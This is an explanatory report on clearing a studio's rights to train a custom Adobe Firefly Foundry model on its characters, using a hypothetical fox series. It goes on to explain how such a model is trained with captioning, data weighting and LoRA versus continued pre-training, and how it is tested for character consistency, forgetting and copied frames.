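The fox series shows how these rules work together. Suppose a salaried artist designed the fox, and the studio then brought in a Canadian co-producer. The studio kept the rights to the fox, but the two companies jointly own the finished episodes. In one episode, a film star voices a pirate heron, and a well-known pop song plays over the final chase.

| Asset | Decision | Reason or next step |
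|---|---|---|
| The staff artist's drawings of the fox | Include | The studio owns them as work made for hire |
| Sketches of the fox from before the artist joined | Hold | The artist would have to sign them over |
| Freelancers' backgrounds | Include those with a signed contract | Without one, the painter may own the copyright |
| Pictures from the finished episodes | Hold | The co-producer should agree in writing |
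| The heron's design | Hold | It needs the co-producer's agreement, and the star's if the heron has the star's face |
| The star's recordings | Remove | Training on them needs a separate agreement with the star |
| The regular cast's recordings | Remove | The same applies to less famous voices |
| The pop song | Remove | The owners of both copyrights would have to agree |
| Sound effects | Include the studio's own | A commercial sound library may forbid training |
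| Scripts | Leave out | Foundry does not generate text, so the gain would be small |

On the first day, the studio can hand over its drawings of the fox, some backgrounds and a few sound effects. That is plenty for a $2 Firefly custom model of the fox but very little for Foundry. The co-producer's signature would clear by far the most material, so the studio should get it first. The agreement should cover who may use the model, how the partners share any income from it, and who keeps it if they fall out.

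A Canadian partner might also have questions to settle with its writers. The Writers Guild of Canada's *Appendix T* records that the guild and the producers discussed whether producers may train AI on scripts, including animation scripts, and describes the issue as rapidly evolving. Studio staff may want to use the scripts to caption the training pictures, but a person can describe what a picture shows without them.

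The studio can keep the chase in the training data once the co-producer agrees, as long as it removes the music track and keeps the lyrics out of the captions.

The star's voice is the hardest item to clear. SAG-AFTRA's television animation agreement covers replicas of a character's voice, so a studio can't argue that the model copies only the heron because the star's normal voice sounds nothing like it. SAG-AFTRA (2024) explained that a replica made during the actor's employment qualifies if contracts and business records show whose voice went into it. A replica made outside that employment qualifies if it sounds like the character. Producers also need an actor's consent to put the actor's name in a prompt. If the studio generated a new voice for the heron instead, it would still have to notify the union and bargain over it, because the rule covers characters that are not human. Hiring another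 actor who can voice the heron well may be the cheapest solution.

That agreement was due to end on 30 June 2026, so the studio needs to check which terms now apply. It also does not cover animated films made for cinemas.

A live-action series would be much harder to clear because actors appear in most shots. The studio could start with empty sets, props, vehicles and creatures, much like the narrower projects that Yunger of Arcana Labs recommended to studios.

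### Artists who never agreed to this

Clearing the legal rights does not establish that the artists agreed to the training. Someone who designed a character in 1995 expected the studio to use it in films and probably on merchandise. They could not have negotiated their pay to account for software that learns from their drawings and produces new ones for as long as the studio likes. Hollywood animation artists generally get no individual residuals, so they would earn nothing from the model's output unless the studio chose to pay them.

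The studio replies that it owns the drawings. It paid the artist's wages, took the loss if the film failed, and has always been free to make sequels and toys without asking the artist again. New animators have long learned a character by copying their predecessors' drawings. This argument is legally strong for staff work, at least in the United States, but weaker for work by freelancers with poor paperwork and weaker still for performances.

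It also does not really answer the complaint about pay. When a new animator learns from old drawings, an artist still earns a wage for the new ones, but a private model can produce new drawings without paying an artist to draw them. Variety's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks* concluded that artists need new protections in their contracts. These would help people joining a studio now but do little for the designer from 1995.

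In the 2025 video-game negotiations, SAG-AFTRA wanted its AI protections to apply regardless of when a performance took place, while the companies wanted them to cover only work done after the new agreement. Members ratified a game agreement that July, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* notes, but it does not govern films.

The unions' leaders have mostly chosen to keep their legal options open and accept partial protections for now. After the 2023 negotiations, SAG-AFTRA said it kept the right to challenge training, which its contract did not mention, and could return to the subject if courts or the Copyright Office found that training requires consent. Some animators thought their union had settled for too little. Michael Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* and sat on the Animation Guild's negotiating committee, warned that the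 AI and outsourcing terms "could lead to the loss of a lot of jobs", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The guild's board replied that more than 90 percent of the committee's table team supported the deal.

Adobe presents Foundry as being on the artists' side. In its post for the film industry, it asked how to protect "the creative universes artists build", and it describes its approach as "protect creators and brands while unlocking new forms of expression". In practice, this means licensed training sources, controls over who uses a model, and more openness about AI with collaborators and audiences. These measures benefit the company that owns a character, but they do much less for the artist who drew it, who is not Adobe's customer and has no say in whether the studio signs up.

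A studio could go beyond its contracts by telling former artists about the project, crediting them and setting aside part of the budget to pay them. This might be a modest cost for a company about to spend months on a custom model, and it would make the claim to protect creators more credible.

### What the talent agencies have said

Talent agencies seem well placed to press for consent and pay, since they negotiate for individual clients and usually earn a percentage of what those clients make. Three of them, CAA, UTA and WME, were among Adobe's January partners. UTA and WME gave no statement in the announcement. Bryan Lourd of CAA praised Adobe for recognising "the importance of protecting creators' rights and intellectual property", but did not say whether CAA would insist on clients' consent before a studio trained on their work, or what clients should be paid.

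Lourd described clients as future users of Foundry, but the same clients appear in the films that studios may want to train it on. An agent can ask for more than the union minimum, which for the star who voices the heron could mean a clause forbidding training on the recordings or a separate fee for allowing it. A former staff artist with no agent and no residuals has nobody to negotiate such terms.

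## Training a Firefly model on a studio's content

Once Adobe has received and tagged the studio's cleared files, its engineers begin deep tuning a Firefly model on them. Elsakr also called this "continuous pre-training" when she described it to VentureBeat in October 2025. The usual name is continued pre-training, because the model undergoes more of the same kind of training that produced it.

Adobe has published very little beyond this outline. It has not disclosed how many pictures a Foundry model needs, how long the engineers train it, or which weights they change. Research on similar models explains most of the process, but not Adobe's settings.

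### Choosing and sending the files

A training set needs varied images, and a film provides fewer of them than its length suggests. A two-hour film at 24 frames per second has 172,800 frames. If it has 2,000 shots, each shot averages about 86 frames, most of them nearly identical. Training a model on 86 frames of a character standing still teaches it little more than training it on one.

A few frames from each shot would probably be enough, and the studio could add artwork that audiences never saw. Animation studios make turnaround drawings, which show a character from the front, side and back on a blank page. These are unusually good training material because they show parts of the character's coat that rarely appear on screen.

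Six weeks before it launched Foundry, Adobe advertised for someone to lead a team that acquires, curates, annotates and versions training data (*Manager, Machine Learning Engineering*, 2025). Versioning means recording which files went into each training run. If a studio later loses its licence to a character, that record is the only reliable way to find out which models were trained on that character.

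Adobe may filter out some of a studio's material. It used automated classifiers and human moderators to keep harmful content out of the training data for Firefly Image Model 5, according to its training summary for that model. Adobe has not said whether it filters customers' catalogues the same way, so a studio that makes horror films may want to ask before paying for a model trained on them.

Studios also worry about leaks, especially of unreleased designs. For the cheaper Firefly Custom Models, Adobe encrypts uploaded pictures with a key the customer manages and stores them in Virginia, Ireland or Japan, depending on the customer's region. It has not published a comparable description for Foundry, although its customers hand over far more material.

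### Captions and tags

Each training picture has a caption, and the captions determine which features an artist can later ask for separately. Suppose a fox character called Brask wears a torn green coat in every training picture. If the captions contain only the word "Brask", nothing in the data separates the fox from the coat, so the model learns to associate the name with both. An artist who asks for Brask in a swimsuit may then get a green swimsuit with sleeves.

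To fix this, the studio needs some pictures of Brask without the coat, and captions that mention the coat whenever it appears. The model can then learn to link the coat to the words that describe it. In general, artists can control a feature if it varies from picture to picture and the captions name it. If a feature never varies, the model tends to link it to whatever name always accompanies it.

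Brask's sister is also a fox, and if the two nearly always appear together, the captions give few clues about which name belongs to which fox. A few hundred pictures of each fox alone would help more than thousands of extra shots of the pair.

The studio also has to decide whether to name its visual style in the captions. If it does, artists can ask for the style without the characters, or try the characters in another style. Otherwise, the model may apply the style to everything. That is convenient when artists want the style, but a problem when they need a realistic image, such as a harbour for reference.

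Captioning 200,000 pictures by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 3,300 hours, or 83 working weeks. Software can draft the captions, but an ordinary captioning program, like the base model, doesn't know the studio's characters and would write "a cartoon fox in a green coat" instead of the character's name. People would have to name the characters in a sample of pictures, use that sample to train a program that recognises them, and check its results. If the program swaps the siblings in 2 percent of the pictures, the model will train on 4,000 captions with the wrong name.

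### How the model learns from one picture

Foundry's image models appear to use diffusion, in which a model learns to remove noise from pictures. Adobe's 2026 job advertisement for the Foundry team, *Staff AI VFX Engineer*, refers to its "custom-trained diffusion and video models". Adobe has not published its exact training formula, but the standard one comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel (2020).

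The training software first mixes the picture with noise:

x_t = a_t · x + b_t · ε

Here x is the picture as a list of numbers, and ε is random noise of the same size. The step t sets how noisy the mixture is, through the two amounts a_t and b_t. The network receives the noisy picture x_t, the step t and the caption c, and estimates the noise. The error, called the loss, is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate:

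loss = ‖ε − estimate(x_t, t, c)‖²

For example, if a number in the picture is 0.5, the noise is −1, and the mixing amounts are 0.8 for the picture and 0.6 for the noise, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise as −0.7, the squared error is 0.09, and removing the estimated noise would give 0.275 instead of 0.5.

The amount of noise affects what the network learns. When noise almost hides the picture, the caption is the best clue to what is underneath, so the network learns to link the name Brask to a broad shape and a colour. When there is little noise, the outline is already visible, and the network learns finer details like the fur and the stitching.

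The loss doesn't measure whether a character looks right. A wrong button covers so little of the picture that it adds almost nothing to the error, even though it could ruin a close-up on a cinema screen. More training on close-ups would help, but the formula gives engineers no direct way to give the button more weight than the sky.

### Four ways to adapt a model

Engineers can use this same loss to adapt a finished model in several ways:

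| Method | What changes | Usual training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | A small, specific dataset | Easily damages earlier abilities |
| DreamBooth | All the weights, in the original version | Three to five pictures of one subject | Made for one subject at a time |
| Low-rank adaptation | A small set of added numbers | A few pictures to many thousands | Limited room for new knowledge |
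| Continued pre-training | Usually all the weights | A large new dataset, often mixed with the old one | Expensive |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specific dataset. DreamBooth is a careful way of doing this, which Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues introduced in *DreamBooth* (2022). They named the subject with a rare word and put it before the ordinary word for its category, as in "a [rare word] dog". Training on a few pictures of one dog can make every dog the model generates look like it, so they also trained the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that the original model had generated. A studio training a model on a fox character would want the same protection, so that the model could still generate other foxes.

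Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits which numbers can change. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced it for language models in *LoRA* (2021), and image-makers soon adopted it. Much of a network's knowledge sits in large grids of weights called matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

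new W = W + B × A

With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, 0.78 percent as many as the original matrix. A reduces the 4,096 incoming values to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so whatever the model learns about Brask in this part of the network has to pass through 16 values.

That is often enough for one character. The files are small, so a studio can keep one for each character and switch them on as needed. Custom Models may work this way, because Adobe stores each one with "delta weights" (changes relative to the base model), but Adobe does not name the method.

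When an artist wants several characters in one picture, two separately trained adaptations can interfere with each other if they are added to the same matrix, and the foxes may swap ears or merge. In *LoRACLR* (2025), Enis Simsar and colleagues combined separately trained adaptations into one model, using an extra training objective to keep the concepts distinct. In *TokenVerse* (2025), Daniel Garibi and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and learned a separate adjustment for each word in a picture's caption, so artists could take a hat from one picture and a pose from another.

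These methods take much less computation than retraining a whole model, and they weaken Adobe's argument that a studio with many characters needs Foundry. But they have mostly handled only a few concepts at a time, and a franchise may have hundreds that need to appear together in any combination. Continued pre-training avoids the merging problem by training the model on all the concepts at once. The model can learn that Brask is a head taller than his sister from pictures that show them both.

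Studies of language models also suggest that large catalogues need more than a small adaptation such as LoRA. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Dan Biderman and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA generally learned less of the new material but forgot less of what the model already knew. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded its capacity. Image models may differ, but a catalogue of 200,000 pictures is more likely to exceed that capacity than a set of 30 pictures of a fox.

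Elsakr told VentureBeat that Adobe speaks of deep tuning instead of fine-tuning because "we're literally retraining our base model". The two differ in degree. Full fine-tuning also retrains the base model with the same loss, so the difference is probably in how much data Adobe uses and how it mixes that data.

### What "overweigh" could mean

Elsakr said that Adobe's engineers "overweigh the model to dial some things differently". SiliconANGLE reported that the retrained models are "overweighted" to emphasise a brand's distinctive elements. Adobe has not published its training method, but this probably means that the studio's pictures count for more in training than their number would justify.

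An invented example shows why they would have to. Suppose that Adobe has 100 million general pictures, the studio supplies 200,000, and the training run makes 102.4 million draws, each of which picks one picture to learn from. The engineers choose what share of the draws goes to the studio:

| Studio's share of draws | Appearances of each studio picture | Appearances of each general picture |
|---|---|---|
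| 0.2% (in proportion) | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 26 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 102 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 256 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 512 | 0 |

Sampling in proportion would show the network each picture of Brask about once, among hundreds of times as many general pictures, so it would probably learn him badly. If 20 percent of the draws come from the studio's pictures, each of them appears about 102 times, while the general pictures appear only a fifth less often. The engineers could get a similar effect by sampling in proportion and multiplying the loss on each studio picture by 125.

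The studio cannot simply ask for the highest share, because a model can lose earlier abilities as it trains on new data, which is called forgetting. The model uses the same weights to draw Brask as it does to draw horses, hands and rain, so changing them to suit the studio can make it worse at drawing everything else.

A deliberately simple model shows how the trade works. Imagine a single weight, w, whose best value is 0 for the general pictures and 1 for the studio's, with errors of w² and (w − 1)². If the studio's share of the draws is p, training minimises

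(1 − p) · w² + p · (w − 1)²

Setting the slope to zero gives w = p, so a 20 percent share gives a weight of 0.2. The studio's error then falls from 1 to 0.64, while the general error rises from 0 to only 0.04. At 50 percent, both errors are 0.25. At 100 percent, the studio's error is 0 and the general error is 1. The first steps towards the studio's style therefore add little general error, and each further step of the same size adds more.

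A real network has billions of weights and can respond differently to different captions, so the trade-off need not be this severe. If the captions use the name "Brask", the network can learn the character while leaving its response to "fox" mostly unchanged. Extra weights help in the same way, because they can store the new material.

Higher shares also increase memorisation, in which a model stores training pictures closely enough to reproduce them. A network trained on the same picture hundreds of times can lower its loss by storing that picture, without learning anything about the character that carries over to a new pose. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) recovered near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, most often pictures with at least 100 copies in the training data. The 102 appearances in the example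 aren't directly comparable, because the models and datasets differ, but they are enough to make memorisation a concern.

Near-identical frames make this much worse. If the 200,000 studio pictures were 100 frames from each of 2,000 shots, the network would train on roughly the same composition more than 10,000 times. An artist who then asked for Brask at the ship's rail might get a shot that is already in the film, which is of little use even if the studio owns it.

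Minor characters are the hardest case. Suppose Brask appears in 40,000 of the pictures and a lighthouse keeper in 20. If each picture is used 102 times, Brask appears about 4 million times in training and the keeper about 2,000. Increasing the keeper's count to 100,000 would mean using each of those 20 pictures 5,000 times, and the model would probably memorise them. The studio would do better to pay an artist to draw the keeper in 50 new poses than to pay for more training.

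Adobe has an advantage in managing these trade-offs because it holds the data it used to train Firefly. Its engineers can mix general pictures from that data with the studio's content during training, a standard way to reduce forgetting. A studio that adapts a downloadable model on its own computers usually can't do this, because suppliers rarely release their training data. It would have to find substitute pictures or generate them with the original model, as DreamBooth does.

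Adobe does not expect a Foundry model to suit every project. Elsakr told VentureBeat that some companies would probably keep three versions of Firefly: a Foundry model for most projects, a custom model for single concepts, and the ordinary base model for teams that want less company-specific knowledge. Keeping the base model makes sense for a studio too, since an artist designing a completely new world may not want every castle to look like the one in an earlier film.

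### How the public accounts compare

A Fast Company Middle East article gives two accounts of the training that cannot both be true of the same model. It first says that Adobe's teams build a model "from the ground up", trained exclusively on the customer's data. It then says that engineers reopen the existing Firefly models and retrain them, so that the result keeps the base model's general knowledge.

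The second version is almost certainly right. VentureBeat quotes Elsakr as saying that Adobe was "surgically reopening" its base models to add the customer's material, and one studio's catalogue is probably too small to train a model from scratch. "Exclusively" may refer to the data that Adobe adds.

The article also describes the finished model as "overfitted" to the brand, apparently as praise. In machine learning, overfitting is a fault in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on anything new. The writer probably meant something closer to Elsakr's "overweigh".

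VentureBeat adds that customers' data often expands Firefly's parameters. Data alone cannot do this, so engineers must be adding weights to the network. They might insert new layers or attach something like a low-rank adaptation, which also adds parameters without changing the existing ones. Elsakr has talked about retraining the base, which suggests that Adobe changes the original weights too, but it is unclear from the public statements how much of the network changes.

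Elsakr also said that Foundry models are not small or distilled. Distillation trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger one, and companies often use it to cut the cost of each image. A full-sized model may keep more detail, but it is likely to be slower, which matters to a customer who pays by use.

The amount of computing used is also unknown. Adobe's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer, Firefly Foundry*, another job advertisement, mentions training on "thousands of GPUs", the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. That figure describes Firefly's training systems in general, not the size of one studio's run.

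It is slightly uncertain whether every Foundry model starts from Firefly. Adobe wrote in the launch release that Foundry models "can be built on top of" Firefly, and used the same words about Disney's models in June 2026. Adobe also plans to use NVIDIA's open models in delivering Foundry, as part of a partnership between the two companies. Those models may only play a supporting role, but Adobe's promises about licensed training data concern Firefly, so a studio has good reason to get the name of every base model in writing.

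### One model or several

In its post for the film industry, Adobe (2026) called the resulting models "omni-models", a term that usually means one network that handles several media. If Foundry worked this way, the network would have a single representation of Brask, and training it on his new coat would update his pictures and animation together.

Most of the evidence suggests that Foundry uses several models. *Staff AI VFX Engineer*, a job posting from May 2026, states that "Foundry doesn't ship a single model" and describes a coordinated stack of image, video, animation and 3D models. The engineer's duties include working out how a character from the image model keeps its identity when the video model animates it. This description is probably reliable, since a recruiter has good reason to describe the job accurately.

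The Disney project also seems to use separate tools. In June 2026 Adobe separately listed a sketch-to-image model, a custom image model and a 3D modelling capability. In its November release with Disney, Adobe described Foundry as already in use at Imagineering and named the two image models but not the 3D capability. The base models seem to be separate too, since Adobe has published one training summary for Firefly Video Model 2 and another for its image model.

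"Omni-models" may therefore describe the package a customer receives, or what Adobe hopes to build later. On its Foundry page, Adobe also uses the more modest phrase "cohesive, multimodal system", which fits the evidence better.

With separate models, Adobe has to train each one on Brask. The engineers can reuse many of the tags, but each model needs its own training run and produces its own errors. One model's output then has to work as another's input. For example, the video model might use the image model's picture of Brask on deck as its first frame. When he turns round, the video model has to generate the back of his coat. If it was trained on different pictures from the image model, the tear may move.

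### What each medium adds

A sketch-to-image model has to follow the artist's lines as well as the prompt, so engineers usually train it on pairs of rough sketches and finished paintings. Few studios will have kept many matching pairs, but software can make substitute sketches by tracing the outlines of finished art. These traced lines are neater than real sketches, so a model trained only on them may follow loose sketches poorly.

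Still pictures cannot show that Brask limps slightly, so the model has to learn his movement from video, with captions that describe actions and camera moves as well as appearances. Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second is 120 frames that have to be consistent with one another. Comparing every part of those frames with every other part would take 14,400 times as many comparisons as for one frame, so video models compress the footage first, which can degrade small details such as buttons. In the job advertisement, Adobe lists consistency over time among the problems that block studios from using generative AI, along with matching the lighting and lenses used on set.

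Enough clean audio examples are hard to find. A series may have thousands of pictures of its ship but only three recordings of the ship's horn. Repeating those three recordings in training would make the model likely to memorise them, as with the lighthouse keeper. The studio also has to supply sounds on separate tracks, because a model trained on finished film sound would learn the horn together with whatever music was playing. Sound for a scene must also be closely timed to the picture, because viewers notice when a door slams a few frames late.

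In 3D, a character needs a consistent shape from every angle. This is easier with a computer-animated film, because the studio already has digital models of its characters and can render as many new training pictures as it needs, each with an exact caption. With hand-drawn characters, a perfectly consistent shape can be impossible. Animators draw Mickey Mouse's ears as round from almost every direction, but no solid object shaped like ears would look round from all of them. However much training data there is, someone has to decide what the 3D version should look like.

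Keeping the surfaces of 3D objects consistent is a further problem. Software creates these surfaces by wrapping flat images, called texture maps, around the objects. According to the job advertisement, textures generated for Substance 3D, Adobe's 3D software, must stay consistent with the main shots from the image model. For example, the coat's green has to match across files made by different models and under different lighting.

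Vector graphics store a picture as instructions for drawing lines and shapes, so a model trained by adding noise to pixels doesn't produce them directly. A system could generate a pixel image and trace it, or learn to write the drawing instructions itself. Adobe has not disclosed which method Foundry uses. Traced pictures often contain hundreds of unnecessary points, which makes them tedious to edit. A model trained on the studio's original logo and signage files might avoid this, but finished films don't contain those files, so the studio would have to find them in its design department.

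### Updating the model

Adobe does not explain how it will update a Foundry model when a franchise changes, or at what price. If Brask gets a red coat in the second season, the engineers would have to resume training with new pictures and captions that distinguish the two coats. They would also need to keep some first-season pictures in the training data. Otherwise the model might lose the ability to generate the green coat, which the toy department still needs.

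A new version of Firefly would be a bigger change. The old Foundry model would not improve, because its weights come from the older base. Adobe would have to train the new base on the studio's material again, and the characters might come out slightly different. A production halfway through a film would probably be better off finishing with the model it has, so the studio should ask how long Adobe will keep old versions running.

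## Testing the model before artists use it

Adobe tests a Foundry model in rounds it calls "readout and tuning cycles." The customer's teams review a batch of outputs, Adobe retunes the model, and the teams review it again. Adobe's three standards are overall quality, fit with the brand, and readiness for real creative work.

The procedure is sensible, but Adobe does not say how many outputs the teams review, who judges them or what share has to pass. Adobe's launch release, product page and introduction to the service contain no benchmark score or acceptance rate for any Foundry model, and no customer appears to have published one.

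Adobe trains the model and helps decide when it is good enough, so it has an interest in the result, and a studio should run its own test. Even with the cheaper Firefly Custom Models, according to Adobe, the person who trains a model can ask colleagues to check its output before publishing the model.

### Setting the test before training

The studio should write its prompts and choose a pass mark before anyone sees an output, because reviewers who have looked at a model's pictures for weeks may stop noticing its habits. The shot list from a recent production is a good source of prompts, since it includes the dull and awkward shots that a demonstration would leave out. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

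| Question | Measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does each character look right? | Similarity to approved drawings, then blind review by artists | Similarity scores miss small errors, and artists disagree |
| Does the picture follow the prompt? | A yes-or-no question for each thing requested | Poor composition or acting |
| Do characters in one picture stay distinct? | Similarity of each character to everyone's drawings | Who is doing what to whom |
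| Do they stay the same between shots? | Comparison of every shot with the drawings and the other shots | Action that repeats or jumps |
| Can the model still draw other things? | Blind comparison with the base Firefly model | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
| Does it copy training frames? | A search for the nearest training picture | Copies of only part of a frame |

### One character at a time

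Software usually compares pictures by turning each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then calculates how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Identical pictures score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The score depends heavily on the network that makes the embeddings. CLIP, a common choice, was trained to match pictures with captions, so it may give a high score to any grey fox in a green coat. In *When Identities Collapse*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) preferred DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone and responds more to local detail.

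Even the better scores are a weak substitute for human judgment. *MIBE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, asked people to choose between pairs of generated images and checked 12 automatic measures against their choices. On the four generators in the main comparison, the best of the 12, a DINO score, agreed with people 63.6 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. A face-recognition measure reached 87.2 percent on scenes with people, but it is made for human faces and would probably be of little use with a fox.

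Similarity scores don't mean much without reference points, which a studio can get by comparing its own artists' drawings. Suppose two staff artists' drawings of a character named Brask score 0.85 against each other, while a drawing of Brask scores 0.70 against one of his sister. A generated Brask that scores 0.72 is then probably wrong, and one that scores 0.80 needs a closer look.

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, can also check the output against a list of yes-or-no questions about the character. *AnimationBench* (2026) used this method to test video models on 40 cartoon characters, 30 of them newly designed so that no model could have seen them. The questions covered appearance, behaviour and personality. The best of eight models scored about 76 out of 100 for appearance, and most struggled to keep a character consistent as it turned around. Exaggerated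 facial expressions also caused many errors, which is a serious weakness in a cartoon. These were general models given a starting picture, so a retrained one might do better. A Foundry test should still include Brask from behind and Brask shouting.

Similar questions can check whether a picture follows its prompt. If the artist asked for Brask on a ladder at night with a lantern, the list would include a separate question for each of those details. A single CLIP score for the whole prompt is less helpful, because a picture of a generic crowd can score well on a prompt that names particular characters.

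Artists who know the character should make the final decision. They could review an unlabeled mix of generated pictures and real production drawings and mark any that look "off-model", the animation term for departing from the approved design. If they also reject a third of the real drawings, some rejections of generated pictures may reflect the studio's standard rather than a fault in the model.

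### Several characters in one picture

When Brask and his sister appear together, features may pass from one to the other. She might get his torn coat, or both foxes might get a face halfway between the two. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBind*, sorted such errors into four patterns:

- **Drift:** a character stops looking like itself but doesn't resemble anyone else in the scene.
- **Swap:** characters exchange features.
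- **Dominance:** one character's features take over the whole group.
- **Blending:** one character resembles two or more of the originals.

Their method allows for characters who already look alike. Suppose the approved drawings of Brask and his sister have a similarity of 0.60, and the sister in a generated picture scores 0.75 against Brask's drawing. The extra 0.15 suggests that the model has given her some of his features. A low score against her own drawing would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether she had taken on his features.

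The researchers tested six image generators on 508 scenes taken from real photographs, each with two to four people. Each generator received a reference picture of every person and a long description of the scene. The two most reliable, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, still blended faces in about a quarter of the images, but blended clothing and general appearance in only 3 to 5 percent. Seedream 4.5 blended faces in 54 percent.

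A studio should read the four rates together, because a low rate for one error can result from a high rate for another. HunyuanImage-3.0 blended faces in only 16 percent of images, less often than the leading models, but 46 percent of its faces had drifted, so there was often no recognisable face left to blend.

These results don't predict how a Foundry model would perform, because the generators worked from reference pictures and had no extra training on the people. Training on thousands of pictures of the siblings together could help a great deal, but two foxes from one family may be easier to confuse than two strangers in a photograph.

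Larger groups of characters are harder to generate correctly, though one published result exaggerates the problem. In *When Identities Collapse*, Chen and colleagues tested three research models on 75 prompts with 2 to 10 characters, generating three images for each prompt. By their measure, the best model lost 49 percent of the identities in scenes with two characters, and all three lost more than 96 percent with ten. But they compared the whole scene with a picture of each character alone, so the score tends to fall as a scene fills up, even if every character is perfect. In *MultiCompose*, Zhang, Zhao and Gao (2026) avoided this by cropping each character out of the scene before making the comparison. They also checked separately whether each accessory was on the right character, and a studio should do the same.

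The human judgments in *MIBE* are better evidence. Two people, who did not know which generator had made an image, checked whether every requested subject was present, looked right and was doing what the prompt described. The scenes had two to eight subjects. Chen and colleagues found that the best generator, GPT-Image-1.5, satisfied both judges on all three points in only 28.1 percent of images. Newer models may do better, but a demonstration with one character on a plain background is little evidence of how a model will handle a crowded scene.

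Features can also pass between characters in video, and *MultiBinder* (2026) includes a benchmark of 100 cases designed to detect it.

### From one shot to the next

*MSBench* (2026) scores faces separately from characters as a whole, because a face that changes at a cut is easy to miss if the costume stays the same. In one of its examples, a woman's clothes stay similar between two shots, but her face changes to a different person's. It also scores backgrounds separately. In another example, the chairs and decoration of a theatre change between shots of the same scene.

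*PersonaShot* (2026) compared nine video systems on the same short scenes and found some obvious failures. In an emotional conversation between two people, one system replaced a character with a vase, another drifted into black and white, and a third changed the characters' identities at the cuts. Seedance and HoloCine kept the characters recognisable throughout.

A studio's reviewers could adapt the checklist in *UEC-Bench* (2026), which covers faces, clothing, hair, lighting and style, and separates errors from normal changes. For example, a turned head is fine, but a different-looking person in the same role is an error, even in the right clothes. Restarting an action after a cut is also an error unless time has passed in the story. This check matters because a sequence in which nothing happens can get a high similarity score.

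Reviewers should compare each shot with the approved drawings as well as with the previous shot. If Brask's muzzle gets slightly shorter in each shot, neighbouring shots may look consistent even though the fox in the tenth no longer matches the drawings.

*GroundShot* (2026) offers a good design for a blind comparison. Its 48 participants watched videos that several systems had made from 40 scripts, with the systems' names removed and the order shuffled. They rated character consistency, fit with the script and overall quality from 1 to 5. The quality ratings closely followed those for character consistency, so viewers seem to care a lot about it. The paper doesn't describe the participants as artists, and a character's own animators would probably be stricter.

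### What the model can no longer draw

The studio also needs to check for forgetting. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) note in *Preserving Compositionality for Robust Multi-Subject Personalization in Text-to-Image Generation* that forgetting is harder to prevent when a model learns several subjects.

One visible sign is that every scene moves closer to the house style, so a request for a realistic harbour produces the painted one from the series. Another is that the model responds to a character's name and neglects the rest of the prompt. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment*, by Bui, Vu and colleagues, gives the example of a prompt for a learned subject wearing glasses and playing a guitar, which produces little more than a picture of the subject.

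To test for this, the studio can run a few hundred ordinary prompts through both the Foundry model and the base Firefly model, then ask artists which picture they prefer without telling them which model made it. The prompts should include hands, crowds, weather, animals and styles unlike the studio's own. Half of them should leave out the characters' names, and the rest should put the characters in places that never appear in the series.

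A Foundry model that can only paint cartoon harbours is acceptable if artists still have the base model, but the studio has no workaround for one that cannot show Brask holding a guitar.

### Near-copies of known frames

Training may repeat a studio's pictures many times, so the studio should check the model's output for near-copies like those that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion in 2023. A copied frame could cause legal trouble if it contains someone else's work.

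The basic test is a nearest-match search. Software compares each generated picture with every training picture, using embeddings made for detecting copies, and a person looks at the closest matches. The prompts should include some exact captions from the training data, since these are the most likely to make the model copy a training picture.

For video, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, compared every frame of a generated clip with every frame of a training clip and kept the highest score:

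copying score = highest similarity(generated frame i, training frame j)

One copied frame is enough to flag a whole clip. Four open text-to-video models were given captions from the 500 most duplicated videos in a public training set, and between 4 and 20 percent of the clips they generated counted as copies. Ordinary prompts should produce fewer, because these captions were chosen to find the worst cases.

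*VMDT* (2025) later found no sign of exact copying in the video models it tested. Even the closest frames differed substantially from the training clips, although one model reproduced the letters "sh" from a Shutterstock watermark. The two results are compatible if copying is rare in general but common for heavily repeated clips, which is the case a studio should worry about.

Chen and colleagues also measured copied motion by comparing how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. By this measure, they counted 19 to 33 percent of clips as copies. A studio would have to interpret such a score differently, because it wants the model to learn Brask's limp. The problem would arise if the model reproduced a complete performance from an old episode against a new background.

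The amount of training data makes a large difference. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small image models on different numbers of tiny pictures and generated 500 samples from each:

| Training pictures | Copies among 500 samples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

Training the 1,000-picture model three times as long raised the count from 2 to 24. The thresholds would differ for a large model and full-sized frames, but the pattern is a good reason to check minor characters, like the lighthouse keeper, most closely.

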